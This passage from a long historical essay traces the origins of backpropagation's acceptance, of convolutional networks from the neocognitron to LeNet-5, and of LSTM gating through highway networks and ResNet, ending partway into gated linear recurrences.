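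Hinton's other argument, which was harder to dismiss, was that gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. This can happen because gradient descent only takes small steps that reduce the error. Nobody could prove that it would not happen, and Hinton concluded that the method was not worth investigating. He did try it once, to see whether a network that had partly lost what it had learned would relearn it unusually fast, but he lost interest when it did not.

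Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Sejnowski. Each of its units is either on or off and switches at random, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. To train the machine, one measures how often each pair of connected units is on together, once while the data hold some of the units fixed and once while the network runs freely. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference between the two measurements. The rule is simple and uses only information available at the connection, which made it attractive as a theory of the brain. In Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton recalls that he and Sejnowski spent about one weekend a month on it and were both convinced that this was how the brain worked, though he no longer thinks so.

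The Boltzmann machine was very slow in practice, because both measurements are noisy samples and the difference between them is even noisier. Training for longer could make a network worse, because large weights stopped it from settling properly before each measurement. Sejnowski tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, and found it about ten times as fast. Even so, when Rumelhart went to a meeting in Pittsburgh that year with slides for two talks, he chose at the last minute to speak about another learning method, competitive learning.

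After more than a year of trying to fix the Boltzmann machine, Hinton went back to backpropagation in what he calls a moment of desperation. His students refused to program it, arguing that real neurons send bits rather than graded numbers, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. Werbos remembered hearing much the same objection from Minsky more than a decade earlier.

Hinton first tested backpropagation on the 8-3-8 encoder, a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. One input is on at a time, and the network must turn on the matching output. In a Boltzmann machine, the hidden units are either on or off, so three of them have exactly 2³ = 8 combinations, and each input needs its own. Hinton looked for that pattern in the trained weights, did not find it, and decided that backpropagation was not much good. He then saw that the error was zero. The network's smooth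 units could take values between 0 and 1, so it had distinguished the eight inputs with a code he did not expect.

Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine even though it needed far more computing than backpropagation, so computing requirements cannot explain his choice. The objections to backpropagation in 1982 were mostly theoretical, and a weekend of programming did more to remove them than three years of argument. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams later reported that local minima seldom caused trouble in practice, based on many training runs rather than a proof.

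### Was it too slow?

Minsky offered a different explanation. He told Olazaran that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult, and that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive to do it". The complaint about repetitions had some basis. Rumelhart's group trained a small network to detect whether an odd number of its four inputs were on, which took 2,825 passes through the 16 possible cases, or 45,200 presentations. The simpler task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs was on took 2,232 presentations. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

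Minsky added that in the 1960s an "efficient" method meant one that needed a few thousand trials, whereas by 1989 a million was not so bad. By the 1960s standard, the method would be efficient on the two-input task but far too slow on the four-input task. Minsky's remark is the best evidence in these interviews that scarce computing held the method back, because it suggests that computers affected which methods researchers thought worth trying as well as which ones they could run.

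Papert disagreed with his co-author, Minsky, that computers had been too slow. He wrote in 1988 that the recent demonstrations could have been done in 1970 "with ease", and he told Olazaran that anyone could have run them in the 1960s without much funding, though someone who wanted to work on backpropagation then would not have got much money for it. Neither man was neutral. Papert was arguing that the new results were too small to be impressive, so it suited him to call them easy. Minsky was explaining why he had passed over an idea that later became famous, and slow computers gave him an excuse. Papert is right that a small network could have run, since a 1970 machine would have needed only minutes for the symmetry task. But finding settings that work takes many runs, and computer time was rationed. Werbos took computing courses partly to get some. A student whose professors wanted a proof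 first was in a poor position to ask for enough time.

### Demonstration and acceptance

Until about 1971, the main obstacle to a first demonstration was probably the on-off neuron, which kept people who wanted to train multilayer networks from seeing that calculus could help them. After that, the delay depended on a few individuals. If Ho had accepted the character-recognition project, there might have been a small working demonstration more than a decade before Rumelhart's. From 1982 to 1985, the delay came from doubts within Rumelhart's own group. This is the best-supported part of the history, because Hinton's account reflects poorly on himself and agrees with Rumelhart's.

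An earlier demonstration might not have changed much. Saito's simulation of a multilayer network, done with Amari in 1967, attracted little attention, and a toy example from Werbos, then a Harvard student, would have met the same complaints about slow learning and local minima. By the mid-1980s, interest in neural networks was growing. Olazaran reports that a meeting on the subject drew 60 people in 1985 and its successor drew 160 in April 1986, six months before the *Nature* paper. A larger conference drew 1,500 in June 1987. The revival had therefore begun before most people could have read about backpropagation, partly because physicists had become interested in networks for other reasons. Papert denied that backpropagation had caused the revival at all, which seems unlikely given how quickly researchers took up the method. But because the field was growing, Rumelhart's group clearly had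 readers whom Werbos never had.

Memoirs cannot show how much of the earlier indifference came from the price of computing. None of these recollections describes anyone who tried backpropagation on a network before 1982 and gave up because the machine was too slow. This is evidence against the view that computing limits alone explain the indifference, but it is not decisive, since people who never tried because they assumed it would cost too much would have had no failed run to remember.

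## When were convolutional networks invented?

Backpropagation adjusts a network's weights, but the designer chooses which units to connect. In a convolutional network, the connections are designed for images, speech and other signals in which the same pattern can appear in different places. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, reported a working convolutional network in 1979, years before most researchers heard of backpropagation, and trained it by another method. Whether he invented the convolutional network depends on which parts of the modern method are essential.

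### The parts of the method

The modern method has four parts. Each unit takes input from a small window of the image. Units that detect the same feature in different places share one set of weights. Downsampling shrinks the output, which makes the recorded position of each feature less exact. Backpropagation trains all the layers together from labelled examples.

Suppose an image has 28×28 pixels and the window is 5×5. The window fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so it takes 24 × 24 = 576 units to cover the image. With separate weights, these units would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights. With shared weights, they need 25. If every unit saw the whole image, the number would be 451,584. The 25 shared weights form a filter, and the 24×24 grid of outputs is a feature map, which records how strongly the feature is present at each position:

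*y*(*r*, *c*) = *f*( Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*r* + *i*, *c* + *j*) )

Here *x* is a pixel's brightness, *r* and *c* give the position of the window, and *i* and *j* run from 0 to 4 across it. Engineers call this sliding sum a correlation, or a convolution if they first flip the filter. The difference doesn't matter when the network learns the weights.

Backpropagation needs only one change. The backward pass yields a slope for each of the 576 uses of a weight, and the slope for the shared weight is their sum:

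∂*E*/∂*w*(*i*, *j*) = Σᵣ Σ꜀ δ(*r*, *c*) × *x*(*r* + *i*, *c* + *j*)

Weight sharing reduces the number of weights, but computing the feature map still takes 14,400 multiplications. The main benefit is that the network needs fewer training examples because it has fewer weights to learn.

Downsampling might replace each 2×2 block of the feature map with its average, which leaves a 12×12 map. A pen stroke that moves by one pixel often stays within the same block, so the next layer's input changes little. A 5×5 window in the next layer also covers more of the picture, since on the smaller map it spans 14×14 of the original pixels.

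### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network designed to model vision in the brain. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found "simple" cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at one particular place, and "complex" cells that respond to it anywhere within a somewhat larger area. Fukushima's network alternates layers of S-cells, based on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, based on complex cells. An S-cell detects a feature in a 5×5 window of the previous layer. A C-cell has fixed connections to a small group of S-cells and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does.

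The S-cells in each layer form 24 planes, and all the cells in a plane share the same weights, so each plane is a feature map. Fukushima simulated a version in which three pairs of layers reduced a 16×16 image to 24 single cells. That network had about 11,000 cells but, by a simple count, fewer than 30,000 adjustable weights. Without weight sharing, it would have had more than 1.1 million.

Three of the four parts are therefore present. The fourth is not, because the neocognitron learned without labels and without computing any error. Each time Fukushima showed it an image, every S-layer went through the same steps:

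1. In each small region of the image, find the S-cell with the largest output among all 24 planes.
2. If a plane has several such winners, keep only the strongest.
3. Strengthen the winner's connections by Δ*a* = *q* × *c* × *u*, where *u* is the output of the cell at the other end, *c* is a fixed factor that shrinks towards the edge of the window, and *q* sets the speed.
4. Make the same changes to every other cell in that plane, and leave planes without a winner alone.

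A cell that wins for a shape becomes more sensitive to it and is likely to win again when the shape reappears, so different planes come to specialise in different features.

Fukushima first trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing each one 20 times in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one of the 24 final cells, a different cell for each digit. The cells still responded correctly despite shifts, moderate distortion and some noise. A second network learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which have strokes in common. Learning all ten digits was much harder. The network could do it if Fukushima tuned its parameters and presented the patterns skilfully, but small deviations upset the result. He thought that 24 planes were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more. The paper gives no error rate on a separate collection of handwriting, so one cannot compare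 the network directly with later systems.

The learning rule matters because it strengthens features that occur often, whether or not they help to distinguish the classes. If a 4 and a sloppy 9 activated the same final cell, the procedure would not separate them. A 7 with a bar and a 7 without one might also activate different cells, and the network could not learn that they are the same digit. With backpropagation, such a mistake produces an error at the output, which is used to adjust the filters all the way back to the first layer. More labelled examples then tend to give a better classifier, which is largely why the modern method succeeded.

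This is a good reason to say that Fukushima did not have the whole modern method, but a weaker reason to deny that he had a convolutional network. The term describes how a network is connected, and his learning rule can be replaced without changing which units are connected. By that definition, one could go back even further, to 1969, when Fukushima described a layered feature detector in which all the units of a layer used the same coefficients. But he set those coefficients by hand, so the network did not learn, and the neocognitron is the better starting point for a history of learning methods.

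### Shared weights meet backpropagation

The earliest clear case of a network with both shared weights and backpropagation is a small example in a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, at any position on a grid and in any of four rotations. Each hidden unit had a 3×3 window, and they forced all the hidden units to keep the same weights. Different training runs produced different filters, including one that responded to compact shapes. The example had only eight patterns, each at many positions, so it showed that the combination could work but not that it was useful.

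Alex Waibel and his colleagues, including Hinton, tried it on real speech the following year at ATR, a telecommunications laboratory in Japan. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1987), they trained networks to distinguish the consonants b, d and g in Japanese words. Software cannot always find exactly when a consonant begins, so a network whose weights belong to fixed moments learns blurred features. The time-delay network avoids this by sliding its windows along the time axis.

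The network's input was 150 milliseconds of sound, divided into 15 frames that each recorded the strength of 16 frequency bands. Eight units each took input from three frames at a time. Three more units each took input from five frames of those eight units' outputs, and the network summed each of the three units' outputs over time to choose a consonant. It had only about 500 shared weights. During training, the group ran ordinary backpropagation on the time-shifted copies of each unit as if they were separate units, then changed each shared weight by the average of the changes computed for the copies.

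Three professional announcers each recorded 5,240 common words. The group used half the recordings for training and half for testing, with a separate network for each announcer. Over 1,946 test sounds, the networks had an error rate of 1.5%, against 6.3% for the best of the group's hidden Markov models, which were then the leading statistical method in speech recognition. The gap varied by announcer, with error rates of 0.9% against 2.8% for one and 2.5% against 9.1% for another. The group had built both systems, and acknowledged in its report that other versions of either might do considerably better. Training a network on about 800 examples took several days on a four-processor supercomputer, whereas training a Markov model took about an hour on a VAX minicomputer.

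In *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (2021), Schmidhuber lists Waibel's network as the first use of backpropagation and weight sharing in a convolutional architecture. The T and C network is an earlier example, but it had only one layer of shared filters, so it doesn't count if more than one is required. Waibel's experiment has the stronger claim to be the first serious test of such a network, because it used natural recordings and separate test data, and compared the network with a competing method.

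Two other groups came close at about the same time. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Spatio-Temporal Bipolar Patterns*, a paper for a 1987 conference, Homma, Atlas and Marks explicitly replaced the multiplication inside a unit with convolution over time. But they did not train their filters by backpropagation. One version used the stored sound patterns as filters, and the other computed its filters with a standard formula from linear algebra. They tested both on a sequence of 32 phonemes built from the same 30 synthetic patterns that had supplied the filters. The first version missed one phoneme and raised one false alarm. The second made no errors on the original sequence, and raised one false alarm after they flipped a fifth of the input values at random. They left nonlinear units and learning rules for future work.

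Wei Zhang, later a doctoral student at Osaka University, presented an image network with colleagues at a Japanese applied physics meeting in 1988. The network kept the neocognitron's shared local filters, dropped its C-cells and used backpropagation to learn letters. Zhang's group wanted to build it in optical hardware, which is especially well suited to shared weights because a hologram can apply the same pattern of connections at every position of an image at once. In *Parallel distributed processing model with local space-invariant interconnections and its optical architecture*, Zhang and colleagues (1990) reported that simulated networks could classify shifted and distorted patterns.

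Zhang's thesis, *Image Processing and Pattern Association Based on Supervised Learning in Neural Networks* (1991), describes two further tests. In one, the network traced cell boundaries in photographs of the inner surface of the cornea better than conventional methods did. In the other, it learned four letters at several angles and could then recognise them when they were shifted or rotated. The thesis summary and the abstract of the 1990 paper both report good results but give no error rates, so Zhang's evidence is harder to weigh than Waibel's.

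### LeCun's networks of 1989 and 1998

Yann LeCun spent a year in Hinton's group at Toronto before he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in October 1988. In a Toronto technical report of June 1989, he measured how local windows and weight sharing affected accuracy. He trained several networks on 320 small images of digits and tested them on 160 others, all made from drawings by one person. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 87.0% right. A network with two hidden layers and local windows, but no weight sharing, got 88.5%. Sharing weights in the first hidden layer raised this to 94.0%, and sharing them in both layers raised it to 98.4%. The first two scores differ by only two or three images, which means little, but the gain from sharing is too large to dismiss.

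Bell Labs' earlier system for reading handwritten zip codes from the US mail used hand-chosen filters in its first layers. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained every layer instead. Their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, and it downsampled by moving its 5×5 windows two pixels at a time. After three days of training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5.0% of 2,007 new ones. A post office can send doubtful cases to a person, so the group also tested the network with rejections allowed. It had to reject 12.1% of the digits to bring the error on the rest down to 1%.

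The group's next network did better with about a quarter as many weights, rejecting only about 9% of handwritten digits to reach the same 1% error rate. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues placed each 16×16 digit in a 28×28 frame and applied four 5×5 filters, so each of the first four feature maps had the same dimensions as the example above. Averaging layers then halved the width and height of the maps.

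Karpathy reran the zip code experiment on a modern computer. In *Deep Neural Nets*, he calls the original the earliest real-world application he knows of for a network trained end to end with backpropagation. Waibel's networks also learned every layer from real data, but they were tested in a laboratory on consonants from three speakers in a soundproof booth, while the Bell Labs group worked with a customer's actual mail.

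The best-known version, LeNet-5, appeared in a 1998 paper on document recognition by LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner. It had seven layers and about 60,000 weights. They trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested it on 10,000 others. Its error rate was 0.95%, or 0.8% when they added artificially distorted copies of the digits to the training set. A fully connected network with 300 hidden units had an error rate of 4.7% on the same test. The zip code digits used in 1989 were a different and probably harder set, so these figures don't measure progress since then. By 1998 banks were using a related system to read millions of cheques a day.

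### Who knew of whom

Anyone who read English could have known of the neocognitron almost from the start, although its repeated reinvention is commonly explained by Fukushima having published in Japanese. He published a full Japanese article in 1979, but his long English paper of 1980 cites a three-page report in the proceedings of an international AI conference held in Tokyo in August 1979. Several of the later inventors knew of his work. Waibel and colleagues mention the neocognitron in a footnote as a solution to the same problem in vision. The 1998 paper by LeCun's group credits it with alternating feature layers and downsampling, and adds that no method such as backpropagation was available at the time to train the whole network.

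The gap between fields probably mattered more than the language. Homma and colleagues, who worked on speech, cite the 1986 chapter by Rumelhart's group but not Fukushima. Waibel's first report, dated 30 October 1987, was stamped "Internal Use Only". His paper for a Tokyo engineers' meeting followed in December, in English with a Japanese abstract, and the journal version appeared in a speech and signal processing journal in March 1989. Someone working on images had little reason to read any of these. Zhang's work was even harder to come across, appearing first at an applied physics meeting and then in an optics journal, and the 1998 paper does not discuss it.

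LeCun probably knew about the speech work, however. Hinton was a co-author of both the T and C example and the time-delay network, and LeCun was in Hinton's group when Waibel's results were new. The 1989 zip code paper credits the T and C example with weight sharing, and by 1990 LeCun's group was citing Waibel's network beside its own as proof that structured networks succeed. The steps from 1986 to 1989 therefore seem to show one idea spreading within a small group of researchers rather than independent rediscovery. Zhang, and perhaps Homma, worked outside that group.

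AT&T also applied for a patent on a network of this kind for reading characters, with LeCun as one of four inventors. According to *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing*, AT&T filed the application on 30 November 1989 and received the patent in 1991. The patent is little evidence of who came first, because the 1986 chapter had already been in print for more than a year, so a valid patent could cover only what the new network added to it.

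### The three dates

| System | Local windows | Shared weights | Downsampling | Backpropagation in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima (1979–80) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, learned without labels |
| Rumelhart and colleagues, T and C (1986) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waibel and colleagues (1987) | Yes, in time | Yes, across time | Only a final sum | Yes |
| Homma and colleagues (1987–88) | Yes, in time | Yes, across time | No | No, computed directly |
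| Zhang and colleagues (1988) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LeCun and colleagues (1989) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun and colleagues (1998) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The convolutional network first appeared in 1979. All four parts first came together in one system in 1989, but dating the invention to that year would mean treating backpropagation as part of the core idea. Backpropagation was a separate invention with its own history, so counting it here would date the convolutional network too late.

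The neocognitron was also the first demonstration of a convolutional network, since it learned to recognise digits. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, the form people use today, were first demonstrated between 1987 and 1989. The year is 1987 if speech counts, and 1989 if the demonstration must use images and report an error rate. Zhang's work on recognising letters would make it 1988 if a report of success is enough.

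The first usable recipe is usually dated to 1998, because the LeNet-5 paper described the network layer by layer, explained how to train it and used a data set that anyone could obtain. Researchers outside Bell Labs did get good results from it. In 2003 Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft reported 0.4% errors on MNIST with a simpler network and a better way of distorting the training images, and found that they could leave out many of the 1998 paper's refinements. But 1998 may be slightly late, because in 1997 Steve Lawrence and colleagues, who did not work at Bell Labs, published a convolutional network that recognised 40 people from photographs of their faces more accurately than the standard method they compared it with.

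There is also a case for 2012, if software for faster hardware counts as part of the recipe. None of these recipes included a way to train a network on large colour photographs in a reasonable time. That took graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Schmidhuber, whose group won image contests with GPUs in 2011, writes that this required a precise understanding of the chips' inner workings. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, released fast GPU code along with the network that won that year's ImageNet photo-recognition contest, so others could run the method without that knowledge.

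## When was gated recurrence invented?

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step of a sequence and passes its state from each step to the next, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. The best-known gated version is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in a journal in 1997. But a 1991 student thesis contained most of that design, and the gate that proved most important in later tests did not appear until 1999.

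### How a gate preserves a signal

To train a recurrent network, one can treat each time step as a separate layer and run backpropagation from the last step to the first. At each step, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function. If the combined multiplier is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn from an input that far back. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. A multiplier of exactly 1 leaves the signal unchanged.

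Multipliers below 1 are common. The S-shaped curve that Rumelhart's group used has a slope of at most 0.25, so a unit that feeds back into itself shrinks the signal whenever the weight on that connection is below 4. Larger weights don't help much, because they tend to push the unit onto the flat part of its curve.

A gated network avoids this by giving each memory cell a more direct route through time:

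*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the content of the cell at step *t*, and *g*ₜ is the new content that could be added. The forget gate *f*ₜ sets how much of the old content to keep, and the input gate *i*ₜ sets how much of the new content to add. In most versions, an output gate also controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. Each gate is a small unit with its own learned weights and a value between 0 and 1.

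Along the direct route from *c*ₜ₋₁ to *c*ₜ, the slope is *f*ₜ, so the fraction of the signal that survives 100 steps is the product of 100 forget-gate values. If they are all 0.99, 37% survives, and at 0.999, 90% does.

The input gate protects a cell's stored value from later inputs. Suppose the first item in a sequence sets the cell to 1, and each of the next 99 items would add an irrelevant 0.1. Without an input gate, a cell that keeps everything ends at 10.9, of which 9.9 is noise. If the gate shuts after the first item, the cell stays at 1.

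### The thesis of 1991

A 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams already described "sigma-pi" units, which add up products of their inputs, so one unit can block another's signal by outputting zero. Michael Mozer built recurrent units that kept a fixed fraction of their old value at each step, which amounts to a forget gate with a constant setting. Researchers had to tune that setting by hand to handle long gaps between relevant inputs.

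Hochreiter (1991) analysed the shrinking error signal in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks"), which Schmidhuber supervised. He proposed a remedy, a unit that passes an error back to itself unchanged. For this to happen, the slope of the unit's activation function times the weight of its connection to itself must equal 1 at every activation, so the function must be a straight line. Hochreiter therefore used a linear unit with a fixed self-connection weight of 1.0.

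He then added what later papers call an input gate, a unit whose output multiplies everything entering the memory unit from outside. He compared the combination to a sigma-pi unit, except that the gate does not multiply the memory's old value. In the notation above, this gives *c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ, the gating equation with *f* fixed at 1.

In one experiment, the network read one of two symbols, followed by 100 others, and then had to report which symbol had come first. In 29 of 30 runs, the output was within 0.4 of the correct value (0 or 1) after at most 4,800 training sequences. The network apparently used the input gate. But Hochreiter had to train the memory unit and the rest of the network in separate phases, on a schedule he set by hand, and he reset the memory to zero before each sequence.

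In the thesis, Hochreiter also proposed a "memory module", in which several linear units share one input gate and one output gate. This is very close to the 1997 design, but he wrote that it still had to be tested. He also reported that limited computing time had kept him from comparing algorithms as fully as he wanted. Some runs took up to a week on Sun workstations, where other people's jobs had priority. This is direct evidence that scarce computing restricted the early experiments, but it does not establish that the scarcity delayed the complete design.

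Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi rediscovered the analysis of the shrinking signal and published a very similar version in English in 1994.

### From two gates to three

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber issued a technical report on LSTM in August 1995 and revised it several times. The journal version, *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), explains the reason for each gate. Without an input gate, the same incoming weight must let a useful item in and later keep irrelevant ones out, so it receives conflicting updates during training. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict without an output gate, because it must release the memory when the network needs it and keep it from disturbing other units the rest of the time.

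The paper also introduced a shortcut for training. Error signals could travel back through a cell's content indefinitely, but the procedure cut them off once they left the cell through a gate. As a result, the computation per time step grew in proportion to the number of weights. In a rival recurrent design with multiplicative units, by Raymond Watrous and Gary Kuhn, it grew in proportion to the square of that number.

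The tests used artificial data, and some required the network to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Another test used the embedded Reber grammar, a set of rules for generating strings in which a symbol near the end must match one near the beginning. According to *Long Short-Term Memory*, a course page at Willamette University, LSTM always learned this task, usually after about 10,000 strings. An older method, real-time recurrent learning, succeeded only sometimes, after about 100,000 strings.

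The 1997 cell had no forget gate, and its content could change only by addition. Hochreiter had noted in 1991 that a linear memory needs sequences with clear boundaries, because otherwise its content grows too large. The December 1996 revision of the technical report *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) describes the same problem. If a cell's inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative, its content drifts to where the output curve is nearly flat, and the error signal still vanishes. To counter this, the report suggests starting training with the input gates almost closed.

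The original LSTM could fail on a continuous stream, where nothing marks the end of one sequence and the start of the next. In *Learning to Forget* (2000), which followed a 1999 conference paper, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins showed that the content of LSTM's cells could grow until the network broke down. When they took test problems on which LSTM had beaten other recurrent methods and ran them as continuous streams, every method failed, including LSTM. With a forget gate, which let each cell learn when to reset itself, LSTM solved the problems easily.

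The forget gate replaced the fixed multiplier of 1 with one that varies, so the network can learn when to forget. This depends on a sensible starting value. If the gate's weighted sum starts at 0, the multiplier is 0.5, and practically nothing of the stored value remains after 100 steps. If the sum starts at 5, the multiplier is 0.993, and about half remains.

Two later changes produced the standard version. In 2000 Felix Gers and Schmidhuber added "peephole" connections, which gave the gates direct access to the cell's content. In 2005 Alex Graves and Schmidhuber replaced the training shortcut, which deliberately computed only part of the gradient, with full backpropagation through all the time steps. This made programs easier to trust, because the full gradient could be checked against finite differences.

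In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues published the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no LSTM-style output gate, and it uses one gate to set both how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to add, so *i*ₜ = 1 − *f*ₜ. A separate "reset" gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing the new content.

| Version | Share of old content kept | Input gate | Output gate | Training |
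|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochreiter (1991) | All | Yes | Proposed, untested | In phases set by hand |
| Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995–97) | All | Yes | Yes | Shortened backward pass |
| Gers and colleagues (1999–2000) | Learned | Yes | Yes | Shortened backward pass |
| Graves and Schmidhuber (2005) | Learned | Yes | Yes | Full backward pass |
| Cho and colleagues (2014) | Learned | Tied to the share kept | Reset gate instead | Full backward pass |

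### Which parts matter?

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues tested the parts of the LSTM one at a time in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015). They made eight variants of the 2005 version, each with a single change, and tested all nine on labelling short slices of speech, reading handwriting from pen movements and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each version and task, they tried 200 random settings of the learning rate, network size and similar choices, then compared the best tenth of the runs. The 5,400 runs took nearly 15 years of processor time.

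Removing either the forget gate or the activation function that limits the cell's output made results significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing either the input gate or the output gate hurt results on speech and handwriting but not music. Removing the peepholes, or tying the input and forget gates together as in the GRU, made no significant difference. Restoring the original LSTM's connections from every gate to every other gate gave no benefit and made the music results worse.

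Removing the forget gate fixes *f* at 1, as in the 1997 cell. The variant kept the peepholes and the full backward pass, so it differed from that cell in other ways, but the result is still good evidence that the 1997 design would have done worse on these tasks than the one people were using by 2015. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) kept only the forget gate. The simplified network classified sequences at least as accurately as a standard LSTM, and often much more accurately.

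The LSTM design in later use differed slightly from the one in the famous paper. The additive cell and its input and output gates date from 1991–97. Gers and colleagues added learned forgetting, and Graves and Schmidhuber contributed the standard training procedure. All of this work came from Schmidhuber and his collaborators, which is one reason the differences between versions have caused less argument than the relation between LSTM and a later kind of image network.

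### The same idea across layers

An ordinary network with many layers has a similar difficulty, because the error signal has to pass back through all of them. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, in *Highway Networks*, applied gates to layers instead of time steps:

*y* = *T*(*x*) × *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*(*x*)) × *x*

*H* is what the layer would normally compute from its input *x*, and the gate *T* sets how much of that to use and how much of *x* to pass on unchanged. The paper credits LSTM for the gating, and Gers and colleagues for the idea behind the gates' starting values, which make each layer mostly copy its input at first. On MNIST digits, ordinary networks became much harder to train as they went from 10 layers to 100, while highway networks did not. But the 100-layer highway network only matched the 10-layer ordinary one in training error, so the experiment showed that very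 deep networks could be trained without showing that the extra depth helped.

Seven months later, a Microsoft group led by Kaiming He presented the residual network, or ResNet, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It has no gates:

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. In networks without this addition, increasing the number of layers from 18 to 34 raised the error on ImageNet photographs from 27.9% to 28.5%. In networks with it, the same increase lowered the error from 27.9% to 25.0%. A combination of several such networks, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

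The ResNet paper calls highway networks "concurrent" work. It uses the word loosely, since the highway networks paper had been public for seven months and the ResNet paper cites it, though the Microsoft group may have started its own work earlier. The ResNet paper correctly identifies two differences. ResNet's shortcut connections have no weights and can never close, and highway networks had not become more accurate at depths beyond 100 layers.

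Schmidhuber dates deep residual learning much earlier, to Hochreiter's thesis. He gives a timeline in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), and an essay of June 2026 repeats his case. Andreas Maier, in *Five Months in Munich*, largely agrees about the origin but describes several stages, from Hochreiter's analysis through LSTM and highway networks to ResNet, which made the method popular.

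The technical case for a single invention is strong on one point. If we unroll Hochreiter's memory unit so that each time step becomes a layer, each layer adds something to an unchanged copy of its old value, just as a ResNet block does. Unrolling was standard by then, and the thesis explains it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, make this argument and add that a highway layer becomes a residual block if *F*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) × (*H*(*x*) − *x*). The algebra is weak evidence, because any layer whose input and output have the same size can be written as *x* plus a correction. Experiments they review are better evidence, because they show that the two designs also behave alike after training. Removing one layer from a trained highway or residual network usually does little harm, while removing one from a 15-layer ordinary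 network brought its error to around 90%.

The Microsoft group, however, argued that it had solved a different problem. Its ordinary 34-layer network trained worse than the shallower one, even though it used a technique that keeps signals from becoming too small or too large, and the error signals reaching its early layers had not vanished. Even the highway group, in *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), called the remaining problems of deep networks "perhaps less fundamental" than vanishing gradients in recurrent ones. The structures also differ, since a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and receives new input each time, while a ResNet has different weights in each block and receives its image once.

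The Microsoft group's follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), bears on both sides of the argument. He, Zhang and colleagues compared different connections in a 110-layer network on small colour photographs. The network had an error rate of 6.61% with the plain connection and 8.70% at best with Highway-style gates, which failed with many starting values. When the group put a gate only on the copied input, the error rate was 12.86% if the gate started half open and 6.91% if it started almost fully open. The network has 54 blocks, so half-open gates leave practically nothing of the copied signal, while almost fully open ones leave about 87%.

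This counts against treating gates and residual connections as the same thing, since the gates made performance worse. But the paper explains this with the argument Hochreiter used in 1991, that a long product of multipliers below 1 shrinks toward zero, so the multiplier should be exactly 1. The connection that worked best is the one in his thesis, without the forget gate that recurrent networks turned out to need.

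The 1991 thesis therefore deserves credit for the additive path that carries an error back unchanged, but dating residual learning as a whole to that year is less convincing. Linnainmaa's 1970 procedure can train a modern network without modification, whereas Hochreiter's unit needs several changes before it becomes a ResNet block. Nobody, including Schmidhuber's own group, made the gated version work in very deep feedforward networks (networks without loops) until 2015, although the group had known about the unit for 24 years. Either the step was harder than it looks now, or few people had a reason to train networks that deep.

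### Gated recurrence in current language models

From 2017, most language models replaced recurrence with attention, in which the model compares each word with all the earlier ones. The computation this requires grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. But an LSTM is slow to train on GPUs because its gates depend on its previous output, so it must finish each step before starting the next.

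Gated linear recurrences remove this obstacle by computing the gates from the current input alone. Each step then has the form *c*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ, with *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ known in advance, and two steps combine into one of the same form:

*c*₂ = (*a*₂ × *a*₁) × *c*₀ + (*a*₂ × *b*₁ + *b*₂)

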